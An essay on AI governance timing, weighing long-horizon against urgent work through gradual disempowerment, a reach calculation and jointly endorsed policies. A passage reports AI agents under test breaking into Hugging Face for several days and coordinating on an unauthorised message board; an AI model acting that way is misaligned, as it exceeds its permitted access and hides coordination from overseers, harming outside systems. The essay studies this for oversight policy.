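*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a severe risk that arises through diffusion. It describes how people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

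Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, which gives people influence even where they have no vote. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

In the economy, a firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even a reluctant owner may have to do the same. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what those people want. In politics, a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police. Taxes on personal income and payrolls raise more than four fifths of US federal revenue. A government that got most of its money from AI companies, and used AI for most of its work, could neglect its citizens and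 still function. In culture, AI could produce most of the songs, news and companionship, and the versions that hold attention would spread, whether or not they are good for anyone.

Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can pay for political influence and win laws that favour more automation. People who might object have less money to organise with and get more of their information from AI. Every step could be legal and make sense to whoever took it, yet people could end up unable to reverse the result.

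This process depends on AI doing a large part of society's work, so it can't get far while AI use is shallow. Slow diffusion would leave time for the four kinds of response that Kulveit and colleagues propose: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions, strengthening democratic control, and studying how to keep whole social systems working for people. Most of that is long-horizon work.

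In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that events would go this way, arguing that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that have changed the course of earlier technologies. Jedlička expects conflict over AI, perhaps set off by the mere prospect of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also think slowly accumulating harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they take those harms very seriously.

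Resistance is likely, but it may weaken as AI spreads. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, people have the most power to set terms now, while AI still does little of the work. Nobody has observed the whole process, so estimating its probability requires judgement.

### Risks that arrive before wide use

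The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks that the speed of diffusion through the whole economy matters much less than adoption by a few powerful users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own models well, so they can use a new one immediately. The group also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

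Neither figure shows that AI is making important decisions, because an official who uses a chatbot to tidy emails counts towards the 51%. But a minister can act on a model's advice without the approvals a hospital needs for a new device, and one such decision can affect millions of people.

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm outside OpenAI before their newest model had reached the public. They broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) reports that the agents used two models, one of which OpenAI had not yet released.

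Toner calls companies' internal use of unreleased models a blind spot in AI policy. The White House now effectively requires safety tests before a company releases a leading model, but by then the company may have been using it for months. OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose the break-in, but Toner says no policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public or the government about it.

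Toner suggests repeating the release tests every few months on a company's best model, released or not. Later, governments could copy the *resident examiners* who supervise large banks from inside. Commentators at the University of Sydney blame the break-in on a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, and reject the idea that it showed a superintelligence emerging. Resident examiners could be useful on either view, because they could check both the models' behaviour and the security of the test environment.

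The break-in therefore shows that governance work has to cover what happens inside AI companies, but some slow work is still worthwhile. Regular tests could start within months. Resident examiners would take longer, since they need training, legal powers and salaries that can compete with the industry's. They will arrive too late if a catastrophe happens within two years.

Better defences elsewhere could also limit this kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that protecting important computer systems against criminals also protects them against AI that acts against its developer's wishes. The AI Futures Project replies with computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password keeps out ordinary thieves but does nothing against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The group thinks the only safe plan against a superintelligent opponent is to avoid creating one that wants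 to attack. Such defences are therefore more promising against today's agents than against systems far more capable than people.

### Could AI do the governance work later?

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an online essay about technical safety research, argues against waiting for AI to do long-horizon research, even if AI can soon do years of research in months. Even a half-finished line of research could help future AI researchers choose what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter.

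Readers of the essay raised several objections. One guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from testing existing systems. Half-finished theory could also send the AI in the wrong direction. Another reader pointed out that AI companies control most of the computing power and might never assign any to an outsider's idea.

Some governance work is harder to postpone than theoretical work. A reader of the essay made a similar point about research on ageing, where AI could speed up the analysis but not the years of observing the same people. An AI in 2032 might likewise analyse six years of hospital incidents in an afternoon, but only if hospitals had recorded them. AI can also draft a new law quickly, but it can't supply public consent to it.

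Other work can wait, such as writing detailed rules for products that don't exist yet. Those rules might take five years to write now, but AI may be able to draft them in a day once the products exist. People would still have to judge the drafts, especially if the AI that wrote them might not be trustworthy, so it makes more sense to start with records, legal powers and people who can tell a good rule from a bad one.

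### Early choices that are hard to undo

A new agency could also open after others have made the important choices. Suppose a government lets AI agents run its benefits system and within three years dismisses the staff who used to do the work. An excellent regulator that opens in year six could improve the agents but would struggle to remove them.

Early choices can also have lasting benefits. In 2000, the US ESIGN Act made electronic signatures legally valid, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with helping people trust online transactions. A law passed now that required AI companies to report incidents could similarly make disclosure the default, and later governments that wanted secrecy would have to argue against it.

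But starting early can make mistakes permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance high-risk, because that could put software that reads scanned forms under the same rules as software that denies claims. They also criticise laws that treat a decision as either fully automated or not. Such laws discourage new kinds of oversight in which people supervise an AI without approving every decision. Early laws are safer when they settle who is responsible and leave technical definitions to an agency that can revise them.

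The AI Futures Project expects transformative AI soon but also defends preparing for dangers that are decades away. One of its examples is antibiotic resistance, which doctors could have slowed by prescribing fewer antibiotics a generation ago.

### How much harm could slow work reach?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on each belief. Let f be the share of all avoidable harm from AI that falls in the deployment phase, when AI is spreading into ordinary use. Let g be the share of that phase still left when the work matures. Long-horizon work can then affect at most this share of the avoidable harm:

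reach = f × g

Suppose powerful AI arrives in a years and takes d more years to spread, while the work matures in m years. If the work matures during the spread:

g = (a + d − m) / d

If AI arrives in 3 years and takes another 10 to spread, and the work takes 6 years, then g = (3 + 10 − 6)/10 = 0.7. If the work takes 11 years, g falls to 0.2. The table shows the reach for several values of f and g.

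| | g = 0.2 | g = 0.7 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.05 | 1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| f = 0.3 | 6% | 21% | 30% |
| f = 0.9 | 18% | 63% | 90% |

Over these ranges, f matters most. Lowering g to 0.2 reduces the result from 21% to 6%, while lowering f to 0.05 reduces it to 3.5%. The result also can't exceed f, so if f is 0.05, it can't be above 5%, even if AI takes a century to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no number, but their view that risks come mainly from deployment suggests a high f, while Alexander's concern about superintelligence in the laboratory suggests a lower one. Better evidence on the speed of diffusion would do little to settle this disagreement.

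Uncertainty about that speed has a smaller effect. We can take 2, 6 and 20 years as typical of the ranges in Alexander's estimate of the diffusion gap, with chances of 25%, 25% and 50%, and assume the deployment phase ends when the gap does. With a = 3 and m = 6, g is then 0, 0.5 and 0.85, and its weighted average is 0.55. If f is 0.3, the reach is about 17%, not far below 21%. But there is a 25% chance that the work arrives too late to help.

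The calculation also assumes that harm is spread evenly over the deployment phase. If use and the resulting harm rose linearly from zero over ten years, only 9% of the harm would fall in the first three, so g would be 0.91 instead of 0.7. An irreversible mistake in the first year would instead lower g.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject any precise value of f. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well, because there are no similar past events to count and no exact model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to decide under this kind of uncertainty all the time, and gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators still thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about. Both points are reasonable. The difference between a reach of 21% and 17% shouldn't decide whether a project gets funded, but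 the difference between 21% and 1% is large enough to affect what people work on.

### What the same people could do instead

People who work on an agency that opens in 2032 have less time to test models that companies will release next month. Comparing the two also requires knowing how *tractable* each problem is (how much extra work would help) and how *neglected* it is (how few people already work on it).

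Suppose N people work on a problem, and doubling that number would prevent a share t of the harm the work can reach. Each extra person then prevents, on average:

reach × t / N

The numbers in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that long-horizon work is more tractable and more neglected than urgent work on the development phase, and that urgent work is ready in time to affect all of that phase's harm.

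| Beliefs | Type of work | Reach | t | N | Share of all avoidable harm prevented per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.3, g = 0.7 | Long-horizon | 21% | 10% | 1,000 | 21 millionths |
| f = 0.3, g = 0.7 | Urgent | 70% | 5% | 2,000 | 17.5 millionths |
| f = 0.05, g = 0.2 | Long-horizon | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 1 millionth |
| f = 0.05, g = 0.2 | Urgent | 95% | 5% | 2,000 | 24 millionths |

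With f at 0.3, urgent and long-horizon work are about equally valuable, and a modest change in t or N could put either ahead. With f at 0.05, an extra person does about 24 times as much good on urgent work as on long-horizon work. Even if only 100 people were doing long-horizon work, urgent work would still be more than twice as valuable per person.

Some evidence suggests that work on deployment is neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do, and that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that journalists don't cover. But lawyers, insurers and medical regulators are already paid to work on some deployment problems, and one more person working on those may add little.

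Tractability varies just as much. For example, a new AI inspectorate could prove useful, as the American steamboat law of 1852 did, or useless, like the 1838 law.

People also can't switch freely between the two kinds of work. A nurse who knows how hospitals hide their mistakes could help design a reporting system but might contribute nothing to research on a model's internal workings. Long-horizon work could be the better choice for that nurse even if f is low. A new graduate who could train for either has more reason to consider how soon the work will be useful.

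### Policies that both camps endorse

Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors disagree about when the greatest dangers will come, but their joint essay in Asterisk endorses many of the same policies:

- **Alignment and control.** Fund research on making AI behave as people intend, and build safeguards that work even if that research fails. Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- **Critical systems.** Don't let current AI control such things as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions by itself.
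- **Outside scrutiny.** Require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- **Government expertise.** Hire people who can follow what AI companies are doing and evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
- **Diffusion.** Let useful AI products spread, because their use brings benefits, shows where they fail and helps defenders. The essay doesn't recommend pushing AI into everything as fast as possible.
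- **Secret progress.** Watch for very rapid AI improvement inside companies, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents out to the public quickly.

Six people wrote the essay, so it isn't a consensus of the field. They still disagree about how much safeguards can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the model to provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* argues that such controls will fail as AI becomes much more capable than people, and that solving alignment is therefore essential. The list also leaves out open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour.

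The essay appeared eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, which the companies disclosed voluntarily. Its proposal on secret progress would have covered such an incident.

### Work that helps at either speed

A project is a safer bet if it pays off both when AI spreads within a few years and when it takes decades.

| Work | If AI spreads in a few years | If AI spreads over decades |
|---|---|---|
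| Incident reporting, including from inside AI companies | Gives early warning | Builds a long record for later rules |
| Technical staff in government | Can check companies' claims during rapid change | Can train regulators in each sector |
| Whistleblower protection | May reveal dangers that outsiders can't see | Stays useful with little upkeep |
| Stronger defences for water, power and hospitals | Limit damage from new attackers | Also limit damage from ordinary crime and accidents |
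| Detailed standards for one type of product | May be out of date before they take effect | Useful if someone keeps revising them |
| A ten-year programme to train inspectors | Mostly too late | Probably essential |

The work in the top four rows can start small. A reporting office could open with a few staff and a simple form, then add legal powers and specialists if diffusion turns out to be slow. Similarly, a ten-year training programme could offer a short course in its first year that prepares some inspectors to start work immediately. If AI spread faster than expected, the government would at least have those inspectors, whereas a programme that taught only theory for the first five years would have produced none.
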